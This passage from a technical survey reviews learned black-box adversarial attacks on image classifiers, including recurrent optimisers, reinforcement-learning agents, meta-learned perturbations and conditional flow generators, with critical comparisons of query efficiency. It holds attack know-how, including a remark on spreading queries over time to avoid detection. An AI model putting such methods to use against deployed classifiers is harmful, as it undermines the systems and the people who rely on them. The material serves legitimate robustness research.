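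At each step, the attacker computes an NES-style gradient estimate, $\hat g_t$, but with one-sided differences. Ruan and colleagues use 20 random directions on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10 (21 and 51 queries per step), so each estimate only roughly approximates the true gradient.

A small LSTM, the UpdateRNN, takes this noisy estimate and returns the change to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \mathrm{UpdateRNN}(\hat g_t).$$

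Ruan and colleagues' recurrent optimiser processes each pixel value separately. All the values share the same weights, but each has its own hidden state, so the network works for images of any size. With ten hidden units, it has only about 500 weights. When Ruan and colleagues followed one pixel value through an attack on an MNIST image, the updates were much steadier than the gradient estimates. They compare this smoothing to that of the Adam optimiser, which uses a fixed formula.

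A second LSTM, the QueryRNN, predicts a separate variance for each pixel value from the previous gradient estimate and the previous update. The attack draws its next random directions from a Gaussian with those variances, so it perturbs some pixel values more than others, whereas NES uses the same variance for all of them.

Calling the diagonal matrix of variances $\Sigma_t$, the estimate is no longer the gradient on average but approximately

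$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_t] \approx \Sigma_t\,\nabla f(x_t).$$

The estimate gives too much weight to pixel values with a high variance and almost none to those with a variance near zero, but it is less noisy because the same number of queries covers fewer dimensions. The attack can get stuck if the QueryRNN assigns too little variance to a pixel value that matters. To limit this risk, Ruan and colleagues use the predicted variances at a random half of the steps and the ordinary Gaussian at the others. When they used the predicted variances at a larger share of steps, the attack first succeeded after fewer steps but with a higher loss.

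The QueryRNN made the gradient estimates more accurate on MNIST, and the improvement grew with the number of directions. Its average predicted variances also resembled the final perturbation of an attack that ran without it, so it seems to find the important pixel values early, using only the attack's own history. Because it treats each pixel value separately and never receives the image, it cannot learn that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, the prior that Bandits builds in.

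### What ZO-LSTM trains on

The training loss adds up the attack loss over all $T$ steps, with later steps counting for more:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\, f(x_t) + \lambda\,\|\Sigma_t - I\|^2.$$

The second term, which also applies at every step, keeps the predicted variances from becoming very large or very small. Ruan and colleagues train the UpdateRNN first, with ordinary Gaussian directions, then freeze it and train the QueryRNN. Each training attack runs for 200 steps, and the gradients pass back through 20 steps at a time. A step can get credit for progress it makes possible up to 20 steps later, whereas the greedy gradient in Meta Square Attack credits only immediate gains.

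Backpropagation needs the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the image at every step. Ruan and colleagues either assume this gradient is available during training or estimate it by finite differences in every coordinate. On CIFAR-10, finite differences would take about 1.2 million queries for each 200-step attack and about 123 million for a single pass over 100 training images. So in practice, the attacker would have to train on a model they own.

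Ruan and colleagues used one classifier for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and each served as both the source model and the target. They trained on 100 images from each dataset and tested on 100 others, so the main results show generalisation to new images but not to an unseen target classifier.

Within those limits, ZO-LSTM's attack loss fell faster and ended lower on both datasets than that of the hand-designed ZO-SGD, ZO-signSGD and ZO-ADAM, which apply standard optimisers to estimated gradients. Ruan and colleagues tuned these baselines for each task and gave every method the same number of directions per step. But they report loss curves rather than success rates at a fixed perturbation bound, and they did not run Bandits or Square Attack, so the results are hard to compare with those of the other learned attacks.

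They also tested whether an optimiser transfers to a different problem. Transfer was difficult when the typical size of the gradients changed, so they multiplied the optimiser's updates by a constant tuned on the new problem. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the optimiser trained on MNIST did about as well as one trained on CIFAR-10 from the start. The MNIST-trained optimiser also did almost as well on a synthetic two-class learning problem as an optimiser trained for that problem, which is more surprising because the problem does not involve images.

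The network probably transfers largely because it treats each pixel value separately. It receives only a sequence of numbers, so it has little chance to memorise anything about digits or about one classifier. The transfer was from one dataset to another and also between classifiers with very different architectures, since the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models differed greatly. The attacker still had to tune on the new target, and needed gradients from it if the fine-tuning went beyond choosing the constant.

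Later work on learned optimisers for training networks suggests that the problem of scale can be solved. *Celo2* (2026) describes a learned update rule with normalised updates, meta-trained on four small image-classification tasks. The rule then trained a network on ImageNet, a task 30,000 times larger, for 25 times as many steps as in meta-training. However, it uses exact gradients, so this result may not hold for the noisy gradient estimates used in a black-box attack.

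Defenders have also used recurrent optimisers. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) uses one to generate the attacked images for adversarial training. According to the paper, a convolutional generator would make training harder to stabilise because it has many more parameters and cannot capture long-term dependencies.

### An agent that learns which pixels to change

*Adversarial Agents*, by Domico and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to attacks on CIFAR-10 images. The agent learns to maximise its total reward over an episode, which is one attack on one image. The episode ends when the target's prediction flips or the agent reaches a step limit.

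Before each action, the agent observes the current image, its correct label and the target's scores for that image. It then chooses $N$ of the 3,072 pixel values and changes each by at most $\theta$. In the main experiments $N = 3$ and $\theta = 0.01$, so each action changes three values by at most 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale. The target then scores the changed image, which uses one query.

Domico and colleagues compare two rewards. Both start from the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, $m(x)$, clipped at zero:

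- RL Max Loss keeps the total change within an ℓ2 bound, here ε = 0.5. The reward is the fall in the margin, $m(x_t) - m(x_{t+1})$, and the attack keeps an action only if the margin falls.
- RL Min Norm has no fixed bound. The reward is $c\,[m(x_t) - m(x_{t+1})] + \|x_t - x_0\|_2 - \|x_{t+1}-x_0\|_2$, so the agent pays for every increase in the size of the change. The constant $c$, set to 1, determines how much a lower margin is worth. The attack keeps an action only if this reward is positive.

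Domico and colleagues discount rewards by 1% per step, which favours fast attacks. Without discounting, the Max Loss rewards over an episode would add up to the total fall in the margin, however many steps the attack took. With the 1% discount, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The agent plans further ahead than Meta Square Attack's controllers do, but not over a whole attack of several hundred queries.

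The policy is far larger than those controllers. A ResNet18 processes the image, and a smaller network on top of it outputs the distribution the agent samples its actions from. The rule for keeping actions also accounts for much of the attack's success, because it turns even random actions into a random search. Agents with untrained policies fooled the target on 59.1% of images under Max Loss and 60.7% under Min Norm. After 5,000 episodes of training, the rates were 75.0% and 86.6%. The median number of queries fell from 1,001 to 554 under Max Loss and from 961 to 608 under Min Norm.

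### The agents against Square Attack

Domico and colleagues trained each agent on 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and held out the other 5,000. The target was one ResNet50 with ordinary training. They ran Square Attack only on the training images, with ε set to 0.4 and to 0.45, and report the average of the two results. Since Square Attack does not learn from one image to the next, its results on the held-out images should be about the same.

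| Attack | Images | Success | Median queries | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Training half | 69.1% | 784 | 0.425 |
| Both agents, first 100 episodes | Training half | 65.6% | 1,279 | 0.361 |
| Both agents, last 100 episodes | Training half | 82.2% | 831 | 0.411 |
| RL Max Loss, trained | Unseen half | 75% | 515 | 0.36 |
| RL Min Norm, trained | Unseen half | 85% | 647 | 0.42 |

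The paper's headline claim, a success rate 13.1 points higher than Square Attack's, comes from the last 100 training episodes, when the agents' median was slightly higher than Square Attack's. On unseen images the trained agents had clearly lower medians, and it is unclear why the two measurements differ so much.

The perturbation bounds also differ. Square Attack changed the images by 0.425 on average, exactly halfway between its two bounds, as expected for an attack that always uses the whole bound. RL Max Loss had a larger bound of 0.5 but changed the images by only 0.36 on average, so the agent did better than Square Attack while changing the images less on average. But if an attacker may change an image by up to 0.5, Square Attack could use that bound too, and it should then succeed more often. Domico and colleagues did not report that comparison.

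Small actions probably slowed the agents. If a Max Loss agent spread its changes over different pixel values, it would need about 430 accepted steps to reach an ℓ2 length of 0.36, not far below its median of 515 queries. The CVPR 2026 version of *Adversarial Agents* uses $N = 5$ and $\theta = 0.05$, which would reduce this to about ten steps.

The trained agents did almost as well on unseen images as on the training half, with success rates of 85% and 87% respectively under Min Norm, for example. The unseen images came from the same dataset, and the agents attacked the same classifier that had answered their queries in training. The CVPR version lists VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 as targets alongside ResNet50. Results on more targets make it less likely that the method depends on one architecture, but they do not show that an agent trained on one model can attack another.

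Training also takes about five million queries to the target, at roughly a thousand per episode for 5,000 episodes. The agent attacks images while it learns, and Square Attack would need nearly as many queries for the same images, so only part of this is overhead. An attacker who wants to avoid detection could spread the queries over time or, as Domico and colleagues suggest, train on a surrogate first. The agent would then have to work on an unseen target, which their experiments did not test.

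### Agents that start from nothing on each image

RIBA, the attack from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, trains a new agent from scratch for each image and discards it when the attack succeeds. It therefore shows how much an agent can learn from the target model's outputs on one image.

RIBA's agent has an actor and a critic. The actor is a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for each pixel value, from which the attack draws whole perturbations. The critic is a network with one hidden layer of six neurons, which learns to predict a perturbation's reward, the margin computed from log-probabilities. After every query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times on the stored results and then adjusts the actor 120 times to raise the critic's prediction, without making further queries.

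Like Ma and colleagues' Simulator, the critic stands in for the target between queries, but it only has to predict one number for one image, and it starts from random weights.

| Target (ℓ∞ bound) | Square Attack: success, average queries | RIBA: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (8/255) | 100%, 147 | 100%, 107 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 (0.05) | 99.6%, 221 | 99.2%, 239 |
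| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (0.05) | 99.9%, 204 | 100%, 311 |

RIBA's clear win is on ResNet-18, but its developers also tuned its settings on that model. On ViT-B/16, the abstract reports a median query count 22.5% lower than Square Attack's (79 against 102), but RIBA's average is about 50% higher, so some images must take it very many queries. On Inception v3, by contrast, RIBA needed fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images, with an average of 2,069 against 2,779.

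RIBA also matched projected gradient descent, a white-box attack, on an adversarially trained WideResNet-82-8, with both succeeding on 18% of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The sample is small, and projected gradient descent is not the strongest white-box attack, but many learned attackers are never tested on adversarially trained models.

These results weaken the case for training attackers in advance. Under the same bound, the Simulator Attack averaged 248 queries on its easiest CIFAR-10 target. The two attacks were tested on different targets, so the figures cannot be used to rank them, but the results show that an agent can be very efficient without source models.

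### Learning across images with only the top label

The best-controlled evidence that an agent learns something useful comes from a different kind of attack, *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), which targets classifiers that return only the top label and tries to change as few pixel values as possible. It starts from an image that the classifier already misclassifies and restores groups of pixels to their original values, keeping each restoration only if the prediction is still wrong.

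Large groups save queries early on, when many of the changes are unnecessary. Later, restoring a large group nearly always brings back the correct label, so the attack needs smaller groups. The agent's task is to choose the group size and the order of testing as the attack proceeds. It has seven options, each combining one of three orderings with a coarse, medium or fine size:

- The Primary ordering tries the pixel values with the smallest changes first.
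- The Safe ordering forms random groups and starts with those that have the largest average change.
- The Memory ordering starts with groups whose pixel values were in successful restorations earlier in the same attack.

Each group contains between 0.1% and 0.4% of the pixel values still changed. A given action therefore has the same relative size on a small CIFAR-10 image as on a large ImageNet one, and at the start of an attack as at the end, so the agent can reuse its experience from earlier images.

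The agent's state is 56 numbers that describe the attack's progress, such as the share of changes remaining, the queries left and how well each action has worked recently. Like Meta Square Attack's controllers, the agent never receives the image. It keeps learning during the attacks, and its weights carry over from one image to the next.

Zhou and colleagues froze the agent and tested it on a fixed set of images to separate the effect of this learning from that of the hand-written restoration rules. After the agent had learned from 40 images, the median number of changed values fell from 165 to 23. It performed significantly worse when they hid or shuffled the state, so it uses the state rather than following one good fixed order.

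In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 that could change at most 1% of the pixel values, RLGPA succeeded on 61% of images. SparseEvo, an earlier attack that evolves the set of changed pixels, reached 25%. With a limit of 0.5%, RLGPA reached 75.5% on a ResNet50 and 73.0% on a vision transformer, compared with 29.0% and 15.5% for the baseline. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the policy generalises broadly. Their frozen test shows that it carries over between images, the same kind of generalisation that Domico and colleagues found.

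Other agents train in a separate phase before the attack. RLAB, from *Robustness With Query Efficient Adversarial Attack Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), aims for a 100% success rate with few queries, and the paper reports lower average query counts than earlier attacks on three convolutional networks for ImageNet. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025), Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues present an agent that adds distortion to sensitive regions and, in the same step, removes it where it has little effect on the target. They also claim fewer queries on average than earlier methods. RIBA's developers object that such attacks have a different goal from the usual one, which is to attack each image independently with as few queries as possible. An agent that must first train on thousands of images would be of little use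 to an attacker who has only a few.

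## Generators that produce perturbations for a given image

Most of the attacks described so far start from the clean image and use queries to build up a perturbation. An attacker who already has a perturbation that is likely to work can try it with the first query and, if it fails, continue the search from there. Attackers can use source models to find such a perturbation. The simplest approach is to find one perturbation and add it to every image. A more ambitious approach is to use a generator, a network that takes an image and returns perturbations made for it.

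### One starting perturbation for every image

In *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021) looked for a single perturbation that fools a classifier on most images after one gradient step on each. The attack was white-box, and the perturbation also worked on new images and on classifiers with other architectures.

Fu, Sun and Wang (2022), in *Boosting Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Meta Learning*, brought the idea to black-box attacks. They concentrate on targeted attacks and train one perturbation $v$ for each class $t$ that the attacker might want. Let $f_1, \dots, f_n$ be the source models, $L$ the cross-entropy loss for class $t$, and $B$ a batch of images. An inner step adapts $v$ to the batch:

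$$v' = v - \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_v L(f_i, B+v, t).$$

The attacker then draws a second batch $B'$, measures the loss at the adapted perturbation, and updates the original one:

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(v - \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{v'} L(f_i, B'+v', t)\Big).$$

This method is first-order MAML applied to a perturbation instead of a network's weights. Each task is a batch of images, and the method uses only the average gradient of the source models.

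The inner step may have little effect, because Fu and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.000015, which probably leaves $v'$ almost identical to $v$. The second batch contains all 1,000 training images, so it is not fresh data. If $v'$ is almost identical to $v$, the method is close to ordinary training of one perturbation on all the images at once.

The attacker adds $v$ to the image and queries the target. If the target does not return class $t$, the attacker continues with NES-style gradient estimation, using 14 random directions and 15 queries per step. Fu and colleagues also add a momentum term, but it carries over only 1% of the previous change.

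They trained five CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each one with a perturbation learned on the other four. Each test used 900 images and allowed 600 queries per image. In the table, RGF uses the same kind of gradient estimate without the learned start, and "random start" adds random noise of the same size as $v$. P-RGF steers its random directions with a surrogate's gradient. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries.

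| Target | RGF | Random start | P-RGF | Learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 85.1%, 271 | 88.4%, 240 | 82.0%, 137 | 96.3%, 130 |
| VGG16 | 87.1%, 272 | 89.3%, 250 | 87.2%, 121 | 97.1%, 108 |
| GoogLeNet | 97.1%, 243 | 98.2%, 221 | 98.9%, 129 | 99.0%, 149 |
| ResNet18 | 98.3%, 203 | 98.7%, 185 | 99.0%, 107 | 99.7%, 81 |
| ResNet34 | 94.0%, 234 | 95.7%, 197 | 96.9%, 134 | 98.3%, 108 |

The learned start cuts RGF's queries by 39% to 60%, while the random start saves much less. GoogLeNet, the only target without a close relative among its source models, is where the saving is smallest and where P-RGF needs fewer queries. The attacks changed the images by about 3 on average in ℓ2, roughly four times as much as Meta Attack did in its targeted CIFAR-10 test.

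In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues trained the perturbation only on animal pictures and attacked pictures of vehicles. Starting from the learned perturbation still gave the highest success rate on all five targets (95.0% to 98.7%), but it used only 18% to 35% fewer queries than RGF. The class that the attack aimed for also changed between the two experiments, so the unfamiliar images may not fully explain the smaller reduction in queries.

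The idea has since been applied to models that take both images and text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that must learn a new shared perturbation for each target, usually from fewer than 20 images. Optimising from zero on so few images tends to overfit them. The attack therefore treats each target as a task and uses Reptile to learn a common starting perturbation.

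### Why the perturbation should depend on the image

A shared perturbation relies on two kinds of transfer. With model-level transferability, a perturbation computed on one classifier also fools another on the same image. With example-level transferability, successful perturbations for some images help the attacker find perturbations for others, even when the classifier stays the same. Yin, Zhang and colleagues use these terms in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*.

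A single perturbation applied to every image can exploit only what the images have in common. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue that the attacker should instead learn a conditional adversarial distribution, which gives the probability of each perturbation for a particular image. They tested the premise in the supplement to the 2022 conference version. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they drew random perturbations with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03125 and kept 10,000 that fooled a ResNet-110. Most of these rarely fooled the same classifier on the other images.

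This test exaggerates the difference. Random noise is likely to fool an ordinary classifier mainly on images that were already close to being misclassified, and it would fail on most other images whatever they had in common. Fu and colleagues' results show that perturbations optimised over many images transfer much better. But a generator that receives the image can in principle do everything a shared perturbation can, and also adapt to the image.

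Learning a distribution also has an advantage over predicting one perturbation per image, because the attacker can keep trying after a perturbation fails. It can draw more samples and use the target's outputs to shift the distribution towards perturbations that work.

### A network that turns noise into perturbations

Feng and colleagues model the distribution with a conditional flow, a type of network that turns random noise into structured output. It produces a perturbation $\delta$ for an image $x$ in three steps:

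1. Draw a noise vector $z_0$ from a standard Gaussian, with as many entries as the perturbation has values.
2. Shift and stretch each entry separately, $z = \mu + \sigma \odot z_0$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ hold one mean and one spread per entry.
3. Pass $z$ through a network that also takes the image, $\delta = g_{x,\phi}(z)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights.

The network is invertible. For a given image, every perturbation comes from exactly one noise vector, and the attacker can run the network backwards to find it. This makes it possible to compute the probability density of any perturbation:

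$$\log P(\delta \mid x) = \log \mathcal{N}(z_0; 0, I) \;-\; \sum_j \log \sigma_j \;+\; \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g_{x,\phi}^{-1}(\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right|.$$

The first term measures how typical the noise vector is. The other two correct for stretching. If the network doubles distances along one direction, the same probability covers twice the range, so the density halves.

On a CIFAR-10 image, the matrix in the last term has 3,072 rows and columns, so a general determinant would be expensive. The flow avoids this by using only layers whose determinants are easy to compute. Its design, called c-Glow, has three blocks of eight steps. In the direction from perturbation to noise, each step has three layers:

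- The first scales and shifts each channel by amounts that a small network computes from the image.
- The second mixes the channels at each pixel, using a matrix that another small network computes from the image.
- The third splits the channels into two halves, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ alone and replaces $b$ with $s \odot b + r$, where $s$ and $r$ come from a network that takes $a$ and features of the image.

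The third layer leaves $a$ unchanged, so the attacker can recompute $s$ and $r$ from it when running the flow in the other direction, and recover $b$ by subtracting $r$ and dividing by $s$. The network that computes $s$ and $r$ need not be invertible, so it can be as complicated as the designer likes. The layer adds only the sum of $\log|s|$ to the log-determinant.

Each block first rearranges every 2 × 2 square of pixels into extra channels, so mixing channels also mixes neighbouring pixels. After each of the first two blocks, half the values skip the remaining layers and go into the noise vector, which saves memory and computation.

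### Training the flow on source models

The usual way to train a flow is to show it many examples and maximise their likelihood. Here the examples would be successful perturbations, and generating enough of them takes a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues instead define the distribution they want directly from a source model's loss:

$$P_E(\delta \mid x) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda\, L(\delta, x)\big) \quad \text{for } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

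and zero outside the bound. $L$ is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival, clipped at zero, and λ controls how quickly the probability falls as the loss rises. Every successful perturbation has a loss of exactly zero, so all of them get the same, highest probability. The flow has no reason to prefer perturbations that fool the classifier by a wide margin.

Training brings the flow's distribution $P_\theta$ close to $P_E$ by minimising the KL divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

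$$\mathbb{E}_{P_E}\left[\log\frac{P_E(\delta\mid x)}{P_\theta(\delta\mid x)}\right], \qquad \theta = (\phi, \mu, \sigma).$$

The loss is averaged over $P_E$, so it penalizes the flow more for giving a low probability to perturbations that work than for including some that fail, which suits a search distribution.

Nobody can sample from $P_E$ directly, but Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient can be computed from the flow's own samples:

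$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z_0}\left[\frac{e^{-\lambda L(\delta,x)}}{P_\theta(\delta\mid x)}\;\nabla_\delta D^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \theta}\right], \qquad D = -\lambda L(\delta,x) - \log P_\theta(\delta \mid x).$$

Training moves each sample along $\nabla_\delta D$, which lowers the loss and keeps the samples spread out by pushing them towards regions where the flow's own density is lower. The fraction in front gives extra weight to successful perturbations that currently have low density under the flow. Computing it requires the density $P_\theta$, which many other kinds of generator cannot provide. The missing normalising constant of $P_E$ only rescales the gradient for each image.

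This procedure is not meta-learning. It has no inner loop, and it trains one flow on all images jointly.

Feng and colleagues also compared the flow with a plain Gaussian on the same 100 images. The flow came much closer to a direct estimate of the distribution of successful perturbations, though that estimate is itself rough because it used only 10,000 points in 3,072 dimensions.

### Partial transfer: freezing the mapping and moving the noise

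If the source models and the target were identical, the attacker could sample from the trained flow and expect most perturbations to work. In practice they differ in architecture and perhaps in training data, and a flow that doesn't fit the target will keep generating perturbations that fail. Correcting all the flow's weights would take far too many queries.

Feng and colleagues keep the mapping weights $\phi$, which are the whole invertible network, exactly as they were after training on the source models. Only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change during the attack. Their method, CG-Attack, works as follows on each image:

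1. Set $\mu$ to the value learned on the source models and every entry of $\sigma$ to 1.
2. Sample a batch of perturbations and send the perturbed images to the target. Stop if one of them succeeds.
3. Rank the batch by loss. Move $\mu$ to a weighted average of the noise vectors behind the best perturbations, adjust $\sigma$, and return to step 2.

The updates follow CMA-ES, a standard optimisation method that needs only function values. Nearly all the reported median query counts are 1 or 1 plus a multiple of 20, so the attack apparently tries one perturbation first and then tests more in batches of 20. On large images, the flow produces only the low-frequency part of the perturbation, so the search covers fewer numbers.

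Separating $\phi$ from $\mu$ and $\sigma$ assumes that flows trained on different classifiers end up with similar mapping weights. If so, $\phi$ captures how effective perturbations relate to an image in general, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can pick out the ones that work on this target. Since the flow is invertible, every perturbation (within the low-frequency part, if the attack uses one) corresponds to some noise vector. The search can therefore still reach a good perturbation even if a poor match between source models and target makes it improbable at the start. Attacks that search the input space of an ordinary generator can only find perturbations that the generator can output.

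CG-Attack's perturbation distribution depends only on the image, not on class labels, so its source models, unlike the Simulator's, don't need to have the same classes as the target model.

Feng and colleagues tested the assumption in their supplement by measuring how often a single sample from a flow trained on three CIFAR-10 classifiers fooled a fourth. The success rates were 74.9% on a ResNet, 84.1% on a DenseNet, 84.5% on a VGG and 92.1% on a PyramidNet. Flows trained on different classifiers also produced similar distributions. Adding 1% random noise to a flow's weights changed its distribution three to six times as much as training on a different classifier did.

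These results show that the distributions are similar, which is what matters to an attacker, but not that the weights are similar, because two flows can represent the same distribution with quite different weights. Whole-flow transfer already worked very well in this experiment, so partial transfer had little to correct.

### CG-Attack's results

Feng and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03125 and a limit of 10,000 queries, and trained each flow on the three classifiers other than the one under attack. The targeted attack aimed at the class "airplane". Among the baselines, SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient's components, and TREMBA searches a low-dimensional space that a network trained on source models maps to perturbations. *AdvFlow* (2020) also searches with a flow, but trains it on clean images so that the perturbed image resembles ordinary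 data. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries on successful attacks.

| Goal | Attack | ResNet | DenseNet | VGG | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | SignHunter | 100%, 135 | 99.8%, 214 | 93.3%, 244 | 97.5%, 162 |
| | P-RGF | 92.2%, 122 | 99.6%, 112 | 96.8%, 176 | 98.2%, 136 |
| | TREMBA | 90.9%, 121 | 97.8%, 126 | 97.7%, 126 | 97.9%, 82 |
| | AdvFlow | 97.2%, 841 | 100%, 1,025 | 98.2%, 1,079 | 99.7%, 858 |
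| | Meta Attack | 100%, 363 | 100%, 412 | 100%, 392 | 100%, 320 |
| | CG-Attack | 100%, 82 | 100%, 43 | 99.9%, 56 | 100%, 30 |
| Targeted | SignHunter | 100%, 894 | 100%, 827 | 99.7%, 1,432 | 100%, 1,112 |
| | TREMBA | 91.2%, 1,125 | 92.3%, 1,123 | 96.5%, 1,332 | 98.1%, 1,082 |
| | Meta Attack | 98.7%, 1,953 | 99.8%, 2,014 | 86.1%, 3,046 | 98.9%, 2,055 |
| | CG-Attack | 99.9%, 696 | 100%, 787 | 98.8%, 861 | 98.9%, 651 |

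CG-Attack's median in the untargeted attack is one query on all four targets, because a single sample succeeds at least three quarters of the time. AdvFlow uses 10 to 29 times as many queries, which suggests that the flow's training data matter more than the flow itself.

The targeted attack takes hundreds of queries, and adjusting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ matters here. CG-Attack still averages 5% to 41% fewer queries than SignHunter, though it fails slightly more often on VGG and PyramidNet.

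On ImageNet, Feng and colleagues used images from ten randomly chosen classes and a perturbation bound of 0.05. In the untargeted attack, CG-Attack averaged 210 queries on ResNet, 139 on GoogLeNet, 77 on VGG and 133 on SqueezeNet, while SignHunter averaged between 219 and 316. SignHunter succeeded on every image, but CG-Attack failed on 2.7% of images when attacking ResNet. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, CG-Attack averages about 475 on ResNet, compared with SignHunter's 278. On the other three targets, CG-Attack still has the lower average.

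Square Attack is missing from these experiments, although the paper cites it. Yin and colleagues later ran the two side by side.

### The Meta Conditional Generator

Yin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CG-Attack, start from the same kind of flow and add meta-learning. They treat the attack on each image as one task. Because an attacker can make only a few queries per image, adapting the generator to a new image is a few-shot learning problem.

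Meta-training takes place entirely on one white-box surrogate, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Let $h_w(x)_k$ be the surrogate's score for class $k$, and $G_\theta(z; x)$ the generator's perturbation for image $x$ and noise $z$. The loss for an untargeted attack is

$$\tilde L(\theta; x) = \max\Big(0,\; h_w(x+\delta)_y - \max_{j\neq y} h_w(x+\delta)_j\Big), \qquad \delta = G_\theta(z;x).$$

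In a targeted attack on class $t$, the loss is the lead of the strongest other class over $t$, also clipped at zero.

Before meta-training, Yin and colleagues train the flow for ten epochs by maximum likelihood on perturbations from a 50-step projected gradient descent attack on the surrogate. Feng and colleagues had avoided this kind of training data, which takes a lot of computation to produce. Meta-training then uses Reptile, with 16 images in each round. For each image $i$, it starts from the current weights $\theta$ and takes four Adam steps on $\tilde L$, sampling a new perturbation at each step, to reach adapted weights $\theta_i$. The outer update is the same as Meta Attack's and moves $\theta$ towards the average of the adapted weights.

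The printed outer step size is 0.0006, so each round moves the weights only 0.06% of the way towards the adapted ones. Taken literally, one pass over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would change each weight by about 0.002 at most. (Implementations of Reptile often hand the difference $\theta_i - \theta$ to an optimiser such as Adam, which would move the weights much faster.)

### Attacking a new image with the generator

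The generator cannot be fine-tuned on the target directly, because that would take gradients from the target. Yin and colleagues first make the surrogate more like the target, and then fine-tune the generator on the surrogate. Writing $f$ for the target and CE for the cross-entropy between two sets of class probabilities, they fine-tune the surrogate on

$$\sum_{\text{past attacks}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(h_w(x+\delta), f(x+\delta)\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(h_w(x), f(x)\big)\Big].$$

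For the image now under attack, no perturbed version has gone to the target yet, so only the second term applies. The attack on one image then has three stages:

1. Update the surrogate's last three layers on the target's recorded answers from earlier attacks and its answer for the new clean image. The other layers stay fixed.
2. Fine-tune the generator on the new image with the updated surrogate, using the same short procedure as the inner loop of meta-training.
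3. Sample from the generator, hand the result to an existing attack, and store the target's answers for use on later images.

Past attacks therefore influence the generator through the surrogate. Most of the answers come from images the attacker has already attacked, so reusing them takes no extra queries, whereas Ma and colleagues' Simulator needs a warm-up on every new image. Many of the reported median query counts are exactly 1, so the counts apparently leave out the query for the clean image.

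The generator supplies the starting distribution for NES and CG-Attack, which sample from a distribution. It supplies the first perturbation for Square Attack, SignHunter, SimBA-DCT and Meta Attack, which improve one perturbation step by step. In Square Attack, for example, a sample from the generator replaces the random vertical stripes. The attacker trains the generator once and can reuse it with any of these attacks and against any target.

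### Results with and without the generator

Yin and colleagues tested six base attacks on four targets per dataset, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 targets were a 110-layer ResNet, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and PyramidNet-110, and the ℓ∞ bound was 0.031. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries for successful attacks, both averaged over the four targets.

| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, alone | Untargeted, with generator | Targeted, alone | Targeted, with generator |
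|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.6%, 457 | 100%, 180 | 98.1%, 1,402 | 99.6%, 1,237 |
| CG-Attack | 100%, 233 | 100%, 141 | 99.2%, 947 | 99.3%, 569 |
| SimBA-DCT | 99.9%, 444 | 99.9%, 169 | 99.4%, 922 | 99.6%, 774 |
| SignHunter | 100%, 183 | 100%, 82 | 100%, 432 | 100%, 289 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 249 | 100%, 44 | 99.9%, 589 | 100%, 106 |
| Meta Attack | 100%, 673 | 100%, 143 | 99.8%, 1,314 | 100%, 912 |

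In the untargeted attack, the generator cuts the average number of queries by a factor of 1.7 to 5.7. The median drops to 1 for every attack and target, so the generator's first perturbation fools the classifier on more than half the images.

Square Attack gains the most from the generator for both goals, probably because it keeps only changes that lower the attacker's loss and so never ends up worse than the generator's starting point. NES follows noisy gradient estimates and can drift away from a good start. In the targeted attack on VGG-19, the generator barely changed NES's average query count (2,739 alone, 2,689 with the generator), although the success rate rose from 92.4% to 98.5%.

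In the same table, CG-Attack did about as well as Square Attack in the untargeted test and clearly worse in the targeted one. Its untargeted attack averaged 230 queries on the 110-layer ResNet and 94 on PyramidNet-110, while Feng and colleagues had reported 82 and 30 for the same architectures. Feng and colleagues had trained the flow on three classifiers, whereas Yin and colleagues' only surrogate was a ResNet-18. CG-Attack's efficiency seems to depend heavily on the number and variety of source models its flow learns from.

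The ImageNet targets were ResNet-18, VGG-16, a wide ResNet (WRN-50) and Inception v3, again with images from ten random classes and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The generator works on a low-frequency version with an eighth of the image's width and height, so it handles 2,352 numbers per image, fewer than on CIFAR-10.

| ImageNet | Untargeted, alone | Untargeted, with generator | Targeted, alone | Targeted, with generator |
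|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97.4%, 1,779 | 98.5%, 982 | 60.9%, 5,434 | 65.0%, 5,187 |
| CG-Attack | 94.1%, 256 | 99.0%, 171 | 89.7%, 2,559 | 91.2%, 2,527 |
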